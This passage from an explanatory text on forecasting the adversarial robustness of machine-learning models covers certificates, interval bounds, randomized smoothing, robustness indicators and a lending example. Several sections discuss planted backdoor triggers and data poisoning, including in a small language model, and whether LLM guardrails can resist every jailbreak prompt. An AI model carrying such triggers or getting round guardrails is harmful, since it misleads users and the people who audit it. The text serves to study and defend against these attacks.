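A lender can also use certificates on new applications, although it sees only the submitted figures, which may be false. If the decision on those figures has a certificate and the true figures lie within 0.1 of them, the true figures would have led to the same decision. The lender could let the model decide applications whose decisions have certificates and pass the rest to its staff.

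The same reasoning extends to any model with a known *Lipschitz constant*, a number K such that moving the input by a distance *d* changes the score by at most K × *d*. If the score is *s* away from the threshold, no alteration smaller than *s*/K can change the decision. For the lender's formula, K is √(0.8² + 0.5²), or about 0.94, so no alteration smaller than about 0.32 can reverse the refusal at −0.3. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) gives the general theorem for models with several possible answers, which uses the gap between the highest and second-highest scores.

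For a neural network, which passes its input through a series of layers, multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid K, but the result may be far too large. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give a K of 1,024, even if the network's score never changes nearly that fast. Some designers avoid this problem by building every layer with a constant of 1. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) points out that a certificate then requires only one run of the model.

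### Interval bounds

Another method, *interval bound propagation*, works through the network for one applicant at a time. A common type of network consists of units called ReLUs, each of which adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero if it is not. The method replaces each number with a range and carries the ranges from layer to layer. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) describes the aim as finding sound lower bounds on the gap between the correct answer's score and every other score. The true gap is never smaller than a sound bound.

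Take a network with two ReLUs:

*h₁* = income − debt

*h₂* = income + debt

score = 2 × *h₁* − *h₂* + 0.1

An applicant with an income of 1.0 and a debt of 0.2 scores 0.5, and the model approves the loan. With misstatements of up to 0.1, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Income lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and debt between 0.1 and 0.3.
2. *h₁* lies between 0.6 and 1.0, and *h₂* between 1.0 and 1.4.
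3. The lowest possible score is 2 × 0.6 − 1.4 + 0.1 = −0.1.

That is below zero, so there is no certificate. Yet the decision is safe, because the lowest score any permitted form can produce is 0.1, at an income of 0.9 and a debt of 0.3. The interval calculation underestimated this score because it combined the lowest *h₁*, which requires an income of 0.9, with the highest *h₂*, which requires an income of 1.1. With a limit of 0.05 instead of 0.1, the same calculation gives a lowest score of 0.2, so the decision is certified.

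Interval bounds take little more computation than two forward passes through the network. But the bounds tend to get looser with every layer, so failure to certify a model is weak evidence that it is vulnerable.

### Why exact verification becomes costly

An exact verifier either proves that a decision is safe or finds an alteration that overturns it. It relies on each ReLU being either on or off. Once we know the state of every unit, the whole network reduces to a straight-line formula like the lender's. But the verifier may have to check a formula for every combination of states, which means up to a billion formulas if 30 units could be in either state, and up to about 10⁹⁰ if 300 could.

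Verifiers avoid most of this work through *branch and bound*. They first calculate bounds for the whole range of permitted inputs. If these are too loose to give an answer, they split the problem in two, for example by assuming that one unit is on in one half and off in the other, and calculate tighter bounds for each half. They discard any half that is provably safe and keep splitting the rest. The leading tools also use bounds that record how each quantity depends on the inputs, which avoids errors like treating one applicant as having two different incomes at once.

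Probably no method can verify every network quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of test problems that turns 3-SAT logic puzzles into small ReLU networks. Each network can give a certain output only if its puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly. Computer scientists have looked for such a method for decades, and most believe that none exists.

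This applies to the worst case, and typical cases may be much easier. Vidal and Ferry (2026) report in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that general-purpose solvers for one class of such problems have become a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s, through better algorithms and hardware. They still list scale as an important obstacle.

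The competition gives some idea of the current limits. One benchmark has 45 networks that calculate how an aircraft should turn to avoid a collision. Each has five inputs and 300 units, which is tiny by modern standards. When researchers first verified these networks, a single property took anywhere from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. The 2025 contest allowed about two minutes per property. Its image classifiers were larger, including one close in size to a standard 18-layer network, with 100 seconds allowed per picture. A tool that runs out of time on a hard case scores nothing, and the case stays unresolved.

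Verifiers are programs and can have bugs. In one verification competition, a tool loses 150 points for a wrong answer and gains only 10 for a right one. One benchmark contains only networks with a planted weakness that PGD, the usual gradient-based attack, has trouble finding. A verifier that reports any of these networks as safe almost certainly has a bug. A forecaster who relies on a certificate therefore also needs evidence that the verifier is reliable.

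### Randomized smoothing, step by step

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) avoided the problem of size by not analysing the network. At the time, exact methods had not scaled beyond networks of about 100,000 units, and could handle networks of that size only if training had restricted what the networks could learn.

*Randomized smoothing* turns an existing model into a new one that decides by vote. The new model makes many copies of an application and adds random noise to every number in each copy, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. It then runs the original model on all the copies and returns the most common answer. A small alteration to the application cannot change the vote much, because the noisy copies look much like those of the unaltered application.

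Let pA be the probability that the original model gives the winning answer on a noisy copy. If there are two possible answers, the vote stays the same for every alteration smaller than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(pA)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse-normal function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(pA) is about 1.28, and R is about 0.64.

The proof considers all models that give the winning answer on 90% of noisy copies of an input. Cohen and colleagues showed that when the input moves by a distance *d*, the model that loses the most votes is one with a straight boundary at right angles to the move. Its vote share falls to Φ(1.28 − *d*/σ), where Φ converts standard deviations back into a probability. With σ = 0.5, the share is still 75% at a distance of 0.3 and reaches 50% at 0.64, which is the guaranteed radius R. No other model can lose its majority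 at a shorter distance. Nobody can prove a larger radius from the original vote share pA alone, because the straight-boundary model changes its answer just beyond R.

Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Run the model on 100 noisy copies and note the most common answer.
2. Run it on 100,000 fresh copies and count how often that answer appears.
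3. Use the count to calculate a lower limit on pA with 99.9% confidence.
4. If this limit is above one half, use it to calculate R. Otherwise, abstain.

Each certificate therefore has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Among 1,000 applicants, the lender should expect at most one false certificate on average. The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if the model gives the same answer for all 100,000 copies, R is only about 3.8 × σ, or 1.9 in the example.

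The certificate applies to the vote, so the lender would have to use the vote for its real decisions. Making a decision takes fewer copies than certifying it. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes, certifying one picture took 110 seconds, while a decision from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds. But with only 100 copies, the model abstained on 12% of pictures. An attacker can cause abstentions by finding an alteration inside the radius that brings the vote close to a tie. A fraudster who did so could not win an approval, but could overload the lender's staff with undecided applications.

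R is also a straight-line distance across all the fields together. If the radius is 0.64, changing two fields by 0.1 each moves an application by 0.14, which is inside it, but changing 100 fields by 0.1 each moves the application by 1.0, which is outside. Adding noise to an income makes sense, but it is less clear what noise should mean for a yes-or-no field such as home ownership.

### Certified accuracy beside attack-tested accuracy

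The table shows what Cohen and colleagues achieved on ImageNet, choosing the best σ for each radius.

| Radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

Within a radius of 1.0, an attacker could change a thousand pixels by 8 steps out of 255 each. More noise allows certificates for larger changes but makes ordinary pictures harder to recognise, so clean accuracy decreases from the top of the table to the bottom.

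Some of the progress since then has come from networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1, whose certificates avoid the chance of error that sampling introduces. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled such networks to between one and two billion parameters. They improved certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 1.0 by up to eight percentage points over earlier networks of this kind.

Comparing these figures with the 73.71% at the top of the RobustBench leaderboard would be misleading, because that score comes from smaller pictures and a different limit on the attack. The attacker may change all 3,072 colour values by up to 8 steps each. Changing them all by 8 steps covers a distance of about 1.7, so a certificate with a radius of 0.5 does not rule out a successful attack of that size.

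A fair comparison needs certified accuracy and accuracy under attack for the same network under the same limit. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) does this, reporting clean accuracy, certified accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack for each network, including at the leaderboard's limit. On the same cases, certified accuracy cannot exceed accuracy under attack, because no attack within the limit can change a decision that has a valid proof.

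Certified accuracy can be far lower than accuracy under attack. *Quantum Interval Bound Propagation for Certified Training of Quantum Neural Networks* (2026) applies interval bounds to small classifiers designed for quantum computers. For one of the simplest models, certified accuracy was within a percentage point of accuracy on unaltered cases. Certified accuracy fell rapidly as the models became more complex, although for one of the more complex models, accuracy under a PGD attack was only 0.14 points below accuracy on unaltered cases. Loose bounds are a likely reason for the gap, but a weak attack would produce the same pattern, and we can't tell which it was from these two figures alone.

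### An interval for the lender

Return to the lender's own model and its 1,000 test applicants. Attacks overturned 330 of its 900 correct decisions, so robust accuracy is at most 57%. Now suppose a verifier certifies 450 of the correct decisions. The test set divides as follows:

| Decision | Applicants |
|---|---|
| Wrong before any attack | 100 |
| Correct, but an attack overturned it | 330 |
| Correct and certified | 450 |
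| Correct, with neither a successful attack nor a proof | 120 |

Robust accuracy on these applicants is between 45% and 57%, and the 120 unresolved cases account for the entire difference. For the population the applicants came from, the range widens by about three points at each end, so the lender should allow for anything from 42% to 60%.

Better attacks lower the top of the interval, and tighter bounds raise the bottom. An exact verifier can do both. If it resolved 100 of the 120 unresolved cases, proving 70 safe and finding alterations that change the decision in the other 30, the interval would shrink to between 52% and 54%. Testing more applicants would reduce the margin of sampling error but leave the share of unresolved cases about the same.

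The lender could also train a different model that is easier to verify, for example by penalising wide interval bounds during training. This often lowers clean accuracy, because a model whose output changes slowly enough to certify may also be unable to separate good applicants from bad. An interval from 40% to 41% is narrow but of little use. The lender should therefore compare the two models' lower limits and clean accuracies before the widths of their intervals.

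The lower limit on accuracy turns a certificate into a forecast that an auditor can check. The lender could claim, with a stated confidence, that its model will decide at least 42% of next year's applications correctly, however applicants alter their figures within the range the certificate covers. The claim depends on next year's applicants resembling those in the test. The figure is far below the 80% that the lender might have hoped to promise, but a search for attacks could not have justified even 42%.

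### What a certificate leaves out

Most of what can go wrong lies outside the proof. The applicant who scored −0.3 has a certificate against misstatements of 0.1. If the lender never checks payslips, that applicant can overstate income by 0.5, which raises the score to 0.1 and wins the loan. The certificate is still mathematically correct, but its threat model assumed smaller misstatements than the applicant could make.

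A suitable limit is particularly hard to state for text. Kaulen and colleagues describe a benchmark for filters that decide, for example, whether someone is asking a chatbot if it is human. The benchmark's designers generated rewordings of each sentence, converted every version into 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained them all. A verifier then checks every point in the box. Some of these points correspond to no sentence anyone would write, and a rewording the designers did not think of may lie outside the box.

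Proofs about altered inputs also do not cover altered training data. If the fraud ring's loans have trained the model to treat an obscure employer as a sign of low risk, a verifier may certify those approvals as stable. Someone who controls the training can plant a backdoor that no practical test would find. Retraining creates a new model that needs new certificates, although researchers have developed ways to check whether two versions agree across a range of inputs. Privacy requires a different guarantee, such as differential privacy, which limits how much one person's record can affect training.

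### Can any fixed set of guardrails hold?

Some researchers argue that the obstacle for language models is fundamental. Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, made this argument in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), which *IEEE Security & Privacy* published in May 2026. NIST summarised the result in its announcement as showing that no finite set of guardrails, the rules and filters that block forbidden requests, is robust against every adversarial prompt.

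The proof adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. It assumes that every guardrail is an algorithm, that prompts may be of any length, and that the policy blocks infinitely many of them. A *checker* accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a proof that the checker can verify. The argument then runs:

1. Choose a large number *n*, and consider the statement "no program of *n* bits or fewer outputs the prompt *x*".
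2. There are only finitely many programs that short, so the statement is true for infinitely many of the blocked prompts.
3. Write a program that searches through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs, and outputs the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof of the statement.
4. This program consists of fixed instructions plus the number *n*. Writing down *n* takes few bits, about 20 for a million, so for large *n* the program is much shorter than *n* bits.
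5. If the program ever output a prompt, a short program would have produced something that no short program can produce. It therefore never finds one, and the checker cannot prove any of these true statements.

The proof as written does not establish Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. The checker cannot prove certain statements about how short a program could generate a prompt, but a filter can block the prompt without settling that question. The prompts in the argument are also, by definition, ones that the policy already blocks.

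A chatbot that accepts only fifty approved questions, all with harmless answers, is a counterexample. It follows a finite set of rules, and no prompt will jailbreak it. To rule out secure guardrails, the argument would also have to assume that the system must answer open-ended requests. Vassilev discusses why such requests are hard to police. A question about how people break into banks' encryption could come from a historian, a student of cryptography or a thief. This ambiguity is a good practical reason to expect guardrails to fail, but it does not follow from Gödel's theorems.

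Vassilev offers a second theorem for real chatbots, which accept prompts of limited length. The limit makes the number of possible prompts finite, so someone could in principle check them all. He argues that Earth does not have enough resources for this, which is surely right but shows only that the check is impractical. The proof also allows for the statement about short programs to be false, in which case a checker's failure to prove it is not a shortcoming.

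None of this affects the lender's formula, where the limit is fixed and simple arithmetic shows whether a score can cross zero. Even if the proof were complete, its conclusion would not give a failure rate. It would hold for a chatbot that fails against nine attacks in ten as well as for one that fails against one in a billion. Nasr and colleagues beat most of the defences they tested more than 90% of the time, and those results are much more informative for a forecaster.

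Vassilev acknowledges that his proof does not show how to find the prompts. According to NIST, he recommends continuing to search for new attacks, updating the guardrails against each one, and preparing to limit the damage when one succeeds. The aim is to make the next attack require more resources than attackers have. This advice does not depend on the theorem, and a forecaster can try to measure the resources the next attack would require.

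### Can test results alone establish trustworthiness?

A separate impossibility claim concerns models that behave perfectly in every test. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, consider any check that depends only on test inputs, their correct answers and the model's outputs. Examples include accuracy and, for models that return a set of possible answers, coverage, which is how often the set contains the right one.

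The proof constructs two models that differ in one respect. Suppose the application form has a field for an employer code, and no applicant in the test data has code 7731. Model F ignores the code, while model G adds 8 points to the score of anyone who enters it. The models give identical outputs on every test case, so no check based on those outputs can distinguish them. Once fraudsters start entering the code, G approves them all. In a synthetic example with a planted weight of 8, the two models matched exactly in testing, but in use one was 82% accurate and the other 41%.

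The theorem is correct, but it applies only when the checks use data in which the trigger never or almost never appears. A tester who submitted a form with code 7731 would see the difference even without the access to the model's internal structure that Shakhovska and colleagues conclude is necessary. That access provides a way to find the code without trying every possibility.

They also count certified robustness among the checks that cannot distinguish the models. That is true only if the certificate does not cover changes to the employer code. If the threat model lets applicants change the code, the hand calculation for G must allow any score to rise by an extra 8 points, and almost no refusals will remain certified. Approvals will, because entering the code can only raise a score. The calculation for F does not change. A certificate also covers inputs that nobody has submitted yet, which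 a test score does not.

The team also tried a poisoning attack on a model that predicts which Telegram messages people will forward widely. They planted a rare cue in the training messages and later added it to other messages. As they planted more cues, the share of those other messages that the model misclassified rose from 28% to 88%. Coverage stayed at its 90% target, and accuracy on matched test data rose from 73% to 89% because the cue made the test easier. But a measure of which features the model relied on shifted as the attack became more effective.

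In a further experiment with a small language model, the attack succeeded in nearly every case, while coverage on clean data barely changed. The team also missed the trigger when they audited the model's explanations, because they used clean messages that did not contain it.

Shakhovska and colleagues say their two models show that such a pair can exist. They do not claim that real models usually contain a dormant trigger, so the lender cannot use the theorem to estimate the probability that its own model has one. The theorem does show that a thousand more test cases from the same source would not change that probability, however well the model did on them.

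## Indicators that stand in for a full attack test

Attack tests and certificates can both take a lot of computation. A forecaster can instead predict robust accuracy from an *indicator*, a quantity that takes less computation to measure. A lender with one small model and 1,000 test cases hardly needs an indicator, because it can run the attacks. Indicators are more useful to people who must choose among hundreds of models, or who want an early warning during training or after each retraining. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, trained more than 1,300 image classifiers and estimated that running AutoAttack on all of them would take at least a year on six graphics processors.

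An indicator has to work on models that were not used to choose or adjust it. To help someone pick between two models, it only has to rank them correctly. To predict a new model's robust accuracy as a number, someone also has to measure the indicator on models with known robust accuracy and fit a line to the results. That line may predict poorly if another team trained the new model in a different way. Most of the studies discussed here test only ranking, which is the easier task.

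### Margin, slope and flatness

The lender's formula from the discussion of certificates, 0.8 × income − 0.5 × debt, shows how several indicators work. The applicant with an income of −0.25 and a debt of 0.2 scores −0.3, below the threshold of zero, so the model correctly refuses them. If the model also converts scores into probabilities of approval with the usual formula, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), it gives this applicant a 43% probability of approval and a 57% probability of refusal.

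The *margin* is the distance between a decision and the point where it would change. Here it is 0.3 in units of the score. Researchers often use probabilities instead, subtracting the probability of the most likely wrong answer from that of the correct one, which gives about 0.15 here.

The *local Lipschitz constant* is the Lipschitz constant for only those inputs within the allowed limit. Here it is 1.3 if distance means the largest misstatement in any one figure, because misstatements of 0.1 can move the score by 0.13. Dividing the margin by the constant gives about 0.23, so the applicant would have to misstate both figures by about that much to reach the threshold. For a neural network, researchers have to search for the steepest change, usually with PGD, and they may miss it.

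The *input-gradient norm* is the length of the gradient of the loss with respect to the inputs. It measures the slope only at the case itself, so it needs one gradient calculation and no search. For this applicant it is about 0.40.

The probability margin and the gradient norm can both be misleading. If the lender multiplies every score by 100, the applicant's score becomes −30, the probability margin rises to almost 1, and the gradient norm falls below a billionth. The model now looks extremely robust by either measure, but its decisions are the same, and a misstatement of 0.23 still brings the applicant to the threshold. The ratio of the score margin to the Lipschitz constant avoids this problem because both grow a hundredfold, so the ratio doesn't change.

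*Flatness* concerns the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, rather than its inputs. Researchers often measure the opposite, *sharpness*, which is how much the loss rises under the worst small change to the weights. In the lender's formula the weights are 0.8 and −0.5. Moving them by a total distance of 0.1 can raise this applicant's loss from 0.554 to 0.568, so the sharpness is 0.014. The idea is that slightly different training data would have produced slightly different weights, so a model whose loss barely changes under such shifts should do about as well on new cases as on old ones.

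### The geometry of learned features

A neural network turns each case into a *feature vector*, a list of numbers in one of its last layers, and bases its decision on that list. Two indicators, ROBY and RDI, measure how tightly the vectors of each class cluster and how far apart the classes are. Song, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *RDI*, calculate theirs as follows:

1. Run the model on unaltered cases and record each feature vector and decision.
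2. Average the vectors for each decision to find the centre of that class.
3. Calculate IntraD, the average distance from a case to the centre of its class.
4. Calculate InterD, the average distance from the class centres to their common midpoint.

RDI = (InterD − IntraD) / max(InterD, IntraD)

RDI lies between −1 and 1, and a higher value is supposed to mean a more robust model. If the lender's approved and refused applicants have centres 4 units apart, each centre is 2 units from the midpoint. If applicants lie 1 unit from their own centre on average, RDI is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. Halving that average distance raises RDI to 0.75.

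*ROBY* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) adds the spreads of two classes and subtracts the distance between their centres. In the example, this gives 1 + 1 − 4 = −2, and a lower score is better. The method then rescales the scores and averages them over all pairs of classes.

Neither formula accounts for how far a change to an input can move its feature vector. A network may place the feature vectors of approved and refused applicants far apart, yet a tiny change to the form could still move an applicant from one group to the other. Experiments are needed to test whether the geometry of unaltered cases predicts robustness anyway.

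The indicators also differ in the access they need:

| Indicator | What the tester needs | Does it require an attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Probability margin | Output probabilities and correct answers | No |
| Local Lipschitz constant | Outputs and, for a PGD search, gradients | Usually a similar search |
| Input-gradient norm | Gradients and correct answers | No |
| Sharpness | The weights, with permission to change them, and correct answers | Only in some versions |
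| ROBY and RDI | Feature vectors and the model's own decisions | No |

RDI uses the model's own decisions, so it would suit a lender, which never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. But an outside auditor who can only submit applications and read the answers could not calculate it.

### A comparison of 1,344 models

Kim and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons. They used three network designs and either ordinary training or one of three kinds of adversarial training with one or ten attack steps. They also varied the optimiser (the rule for updating weights), the batch size (the number of pictures per update), data augmentation, extra data and early stopping. Using every combination of these settings produced 1,344 models for CIFAR-10. The attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

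The main target was the *robust generalisation gap*, which is robust accuracy on the training pictures minus robust accuracy on the test pictures. The gap ranged from zero to about 70 percentage points. Some models withstood the attack on every training picture, but none withstood it on more than about 65% of the test pictures.

To compare rankings, the team used Kendall's rank correlation:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

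A τ of 1 means the indicator and the gap rank all the models in the same order, −1 means they rank them in exactly opposite orders, and 0 means no overall agreement. The table gives τ over all the models, for the gap and for robust accuracy on the test pictures. The researchers calculated the measures on the training pictures.

| Measure | τ with the gap | τ with test robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
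| Probability margin | 0.24 | −0.14 |
| Input-gradient norm | −0.42 | −0.17 |
| Sharpness | −0.07 | 0.18 |
| Local Lipschitz constant | −0.23 | −0.40 |
| Loss on attacked pictures | −0.78 | −0.58 |
| Probability margin on attacked pictures | 0.79 | 0.60 |

Among the measures that need no attack, the input-gradient norm was the most consistent. Its τ with the gap was −0.42, meaning that in 71% of pairs, the model with the larger gradient norm had the smaller gap. Among models with similar losses on attacked pictures, it still had the strongest correlation of any measure, at −0.35.

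No measure was reliable in every training setup. When only the batch size changed, τ for the input-gradient norm averaged −0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.45, so in some setups the relationship vanished or reversed. The spreads were even larger for some other settings, but this is partly an artefact. For example, the number of attack steps had only two values, so each comparison involved two models and τ could only be 1 or −1.

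The two measures with values near 0.8 require an attack on the training pictures, so they save little work. Part of their correlation with the gap also follows from how the gap is defined. One of its two terms is robust accuracy on the training pictures, which is high when a model has a low loss on attacked versions of those pictures.

A model can also have a small gap without being robust. If it fails on every attacked picture in both training and testing, its gap is zero. The input-gradient norm ranks only about 58% of pairs correctly by robust accuracy, assuming that a smaller gradient means a more robust model. A linear fit using this norm and the loss on attacked pictures explained 91% of the variation in the gap among the more robust models, but a similar fit explained only 9% of the variation in test robust accuracy. A forecaster could estimate test robust accuracy by subtracting the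 predicted gap from robust accuracy on the training data, but measuring robust accuracy on the training data requires an attack.

The researchers scored the models with ten steps of PGD because AutoAttack would have taken too long. To check this choice, they calculated the gap with both attacks for 30 models from RobustBench, and the results were almost proportional for all but two. This suggests that PGD is adequate for models with ordinary adversarial training, but an indicator fitted to PGD results could repeat PGD's errors on a model that masks its gradients.

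### How a correlation can vanish or reverse

Averaging over many training setups can hide a real relationship or create a misleading one, an effect known as Simpson's paradox. In the following invented example, three models stopped training early and three trained to the end.

| Training | Indicator | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped early | 1 | 12 points |
| Stopped early | 2 | 11 points |
| Stopped early | 3 | 10 points |
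| Trained to the end | 4 | 42 points |
| Trained to the end | 5 | 41 points |
| Trained to the end | 6 | 40 points |

Within each group, a higher indicator always goes with a smaller gap, so τ is −1. But every model that trained to the end has both a higher indicator and a larger gap than every model that stopped early. A higher indicator therefore goes with a smaller gap in the six pairs within groups and with a larger gap in the nine pairs across groups. Over all six models, τ is (9 − 6)/15 = +0.2. A forecaster who saw only that figure would expect a higher indicator to mean a larger gap, which is wrong for every pair within a group.

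Kim and colleagues found several real cases, including *boundary thickness*. This measures the distance, along the path from a picture to its attacked version, between the point where the model is confidently correct and the point where it changes its decision. Earlier researchers had proposed it as an indicator after comparing models from a single kind of adversarial training. Its correlation with the gap was −0.02 over all 1,344 models, but −0.50 among models with a low loss on attacked training pictures.

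Network design can have the same effect. One measure of the total size of a network's weights correlated with the gap at τ = 0.18 across all models, but at an average of τ = 0.37 among models of the same design. The measure ranged from roughly 50 to 100 for the smallest design and from 140 to 200 for a larger one, so comparisons between designs mostly reflected network size.

An overall correlation can also overstate how useful an indicator is. A flatness measure calculated on attacked images had an overall correlation of 0.59, but mainly because it separated robust models from models with no robustness. Among the robust models, the correlation fell to 0.26, so the measure would be much less useful for choosing between two adversarially trained models.

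Which correlation matters depends on the decision. A lender comparing new versions of its own model, all trained the same way, needs a correlation that holds among models trained that way. If it is comparing products from several suppliers, the correlation has to hold across different training methods, and such a correlation is harder to find.

### ROBY against RDI

The published results on feature geometry contradict each other. Chen and colleagues trained ten well-known networks on each of three image datasets and measured how often PGD fooled them. The correlation between ROBY and the attack's success rate ranged from 0.89 to 0.98, depending on the dataset and the type of attack. ROBY correctly ordered all 135 pairs of models in their main tables (45 per dataset).

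Song and colleagues tested ROBY on six networks for each of the same three datasets. By their figures, it ordered 22 of 45 pairs of networks correctly, about what chance would give. It did better on two datasets with more classes, where it ordered 28 of 36 pairs correctly. Their own indicator, RDI, ordered every pair correctly on all five image datasets and on a set of spoken commands.

They blame ROBY's rescaling, which adjusts distances separately within each model and so makes the final scores hard to compare between models. The original paper's printed formula also contradicts its step-by-step algorithm, giving a worse score to a model with tighter classes where the algorithm gives a better one. Song and colleagues' version follows the algorithm.

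In both papers, the researchers tested an indicator they had just invented on models they had trained themselves, and it ranked the models perfectly. ROBY did not rank models perfectly when another team tested it, and RDI needs the same kind of test.

The attacks used to test RDI were also weak. For CIFAR-10, Song and colleagues allowed each colour value to change by 0.1, or about 25 on the 0–255 scale. But their PGD attack took ten steps of 0.0025, so it could move a value by at most 0.025 from its starting point. All six models had ordinary training, yet they still classified between 9% and 25% of the attacked pictures correctly, averaged over four attacks. The ordinary model on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of zero at a limit a third as large. A thorough attack would probably bring all six models close to zero, leaving almost no difference between them to rank. RDI may therefore predict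 how well an undefended model resists a weak attack.

A more useful test is whether an indicator reflects adversarial training, which makes a large difference under strong attacks. ROBY, for which lower scores are better, hardly does. In Chen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, adversarial training moved one network's score from 0.4138 to 0.4133 and made another's slightly worse. An ordinary version of one network scored 0.2088, far better than the 0.6003 of an adversarially trained version of another. Song and colleagues report that adversarial training raised RDI for almost all their models. That is encouraging, but it compares each network only with its own earlier version, so it doesn't show that RDI can rank defended models against each other.

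*Estimating the Robustness of Classification Models* (Ho, Pfreundt and colleagues, 2021) provides independent evidence against relying on these distances alone. Across twelve networks trained on ImageNet, a measure of the overlap between within-class and between-class distances explained only 27% of the variation in robustness to fog, blur and similar image damage.

They had more success with clustering. Their method groups the feature vectors without using the correct answers, then measures purity, the share of pictures that belong to the most common class in their group. They combined the purity from two clustering methods and divided it by clean accuracy. The resulting indicator explained 87% of the variation between models under ordinary damage. For two simple attacks, it explained 66% (DeepFool) and 44% (FGSM), at perturbation sizes where some models still coped better than others. With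 only twelve models, the 95% range for the FGSM figure runs from roughly 2% to 80%. The drop from 87% is a reason not to treat resistance to accidental damage as evidence of resistance to attack.

### Brain-likeness benchmarks

People are rarely fooled by the tiny changes that fool image classifiers, so a model that processes pictures more like a brain might be harder to attack. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, 2025) tested this idea on 118 models, using 106 benchmarks from an existing library. Some benchmarks compare a model's internal activity with recordings from the visual cortex of primates, others compare its answers with human behaviour, and the rest measure performance on tasks such as recognising distorted pictures.

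Unlike the studies of ROBY and RDI, this one used AutoAttack. Its perturbation limits were 0.25/255, 0.5/255 and 1/255, much smaller than the usual 8/255, chosen so that the models' results would differ. The researchers left out seven models with a component that imitates the visual cortex because AutoAttack could not run on them. They suspect gradient masking, which would mean that earlier tests had overestimated how robust these models were.

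Average scores were poor predictors of robust accuracy. The average for brain recordings explained at most 13% of the variation, the average for human behaviour about 7%, and the average for performance tasks at most 27%.

A few individual benchmarks had much stronger correlations. Several of them measure responses to texture, or whether a model recognises objects by shape when shape and texture conflict. These are plausible leads, but the team picked them out after seeing all the results. With 106 benchmarks and three attack limits, there are 318 correlations, and about 16 would pass the usual 5% significance test even if none of the benchmarks were related to robustness. Testing the best few on new models would show whether they can predict robustness.

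### Are more accurate models more robust?

Clean accuracy is the easiest indicator to obtain, since every developer already measures it. Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016), in *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?*, concluded that more accurate models are harder to fool. They compared eight ImageNet networks, with error rates from 43% down to 25%, on 10,000 pictures that all eight had classified correctly. Three quick gradient-based attacks generally needed larger changes to fool the more accurate networks. For one picture of a tiger shark, the largest change to any colour value was 1 step out of 255 for a network with a 32% error rate and 9 steps for the most accurate network.

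Other results conflict with this. On CIFAR-10, the least accurate of Song and colleagues' six networks withstood their attacks best. On CIFAR-100, ranking the networks by clean accuracy gave exactly the same order as ranking them by robustness. RDI also produced this order, so there it offered no advantage over clean accuracy, which the developers already had.

The leaderboard results suggest an explanation, which is that the training method affects robustness far more than a point or two of clean accuracy does. The leading defended model on RobustBench has a clean accuracy only about a point below that of an ordinary model whose robust accuracy is zero. Rozsa and colleagues compared only networks without adversarial training, and a relationship within that group can disappear once defended models are included, which is another example of Simpson's paradox. A forecaster who doesn't know how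 a model was trained should therefore not treat high clean accuracy as a sign of robustness.

### New models and new training goals

Kim and colleagues also fitted a straight-line formula to four-fifths of the models, used it to predict the gap for the remaining fifth, and repeated this until they had tested every model. The loss on attacked pictures alone gave an average τ of 0.72, and adding three more measures raised it to 0.82. These are good results, but the formula still required an attack, and the held-back models came from the same training recipes as the rest.

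A harder test used more than 100 RobustBench models built by other people. One measure, the *path norm*, is calculated by squaring every weight in a network, feeding in an input of all ones and adding up the outputs. Its correlation with the gap was 0.35 on the team's own models but only 0.02 on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 models. The input-gradient norm continued to track the gap on all three image datasets. That makes it the best supported of the attack-free measures, though only for predicting the gap and only for images.

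For the lender, the most defensible use of an indicator is deciding when to run a full attack test. If it retrains its model in the same way every month, it could record each version's average margin and gradient norm, and repeat the test whenever either moves outside its usual range. It wouldn't need to know whether a rise or a fall means the model is weaker. It should still run the full test on a regular schedule, because a model can become weaker without either number changing much.

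An indicator may also stop predicting robustness once developers train for it. Song and colleagues propose building RDI into training to make models robust with less computation than adversarial training. A network could raise its RDI by grouping unaltered inputs more tightly, even if altering an input still moved it just as far. The higher RDI would then be evidence only that the training had met its goal, and developers would need an attack test or a certificate to tell whether the model had become harder to fool.

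## What the training data reveals about vulnerability

Attack tests, certificates and most indicators require a trained model. A lender that has collected its data might want a warning before it pays for training. Researchers have asked whether the data limits the robust accuracy any model can achieve against evasion, and how much damage a given number of false records could do in a poisoning attack.

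### Why a small error rate might be enough for an attacker

Suppose a model gets 5% of inputs wrong, and these inputs form its error region. An attacker who can move an input by up to a distance ε will succeed on any input within ε of that region, so the share of inputs open to attack is the size of the error region once expanded by ε in every direction.

In some kinds of data, every sizeable region lies close to almost all other inputs. Mathematicians call this *concentration of measure*. Write μ(E) for the share of inputs in a region E, and E*ε* for the region after expansion. The concentration function is

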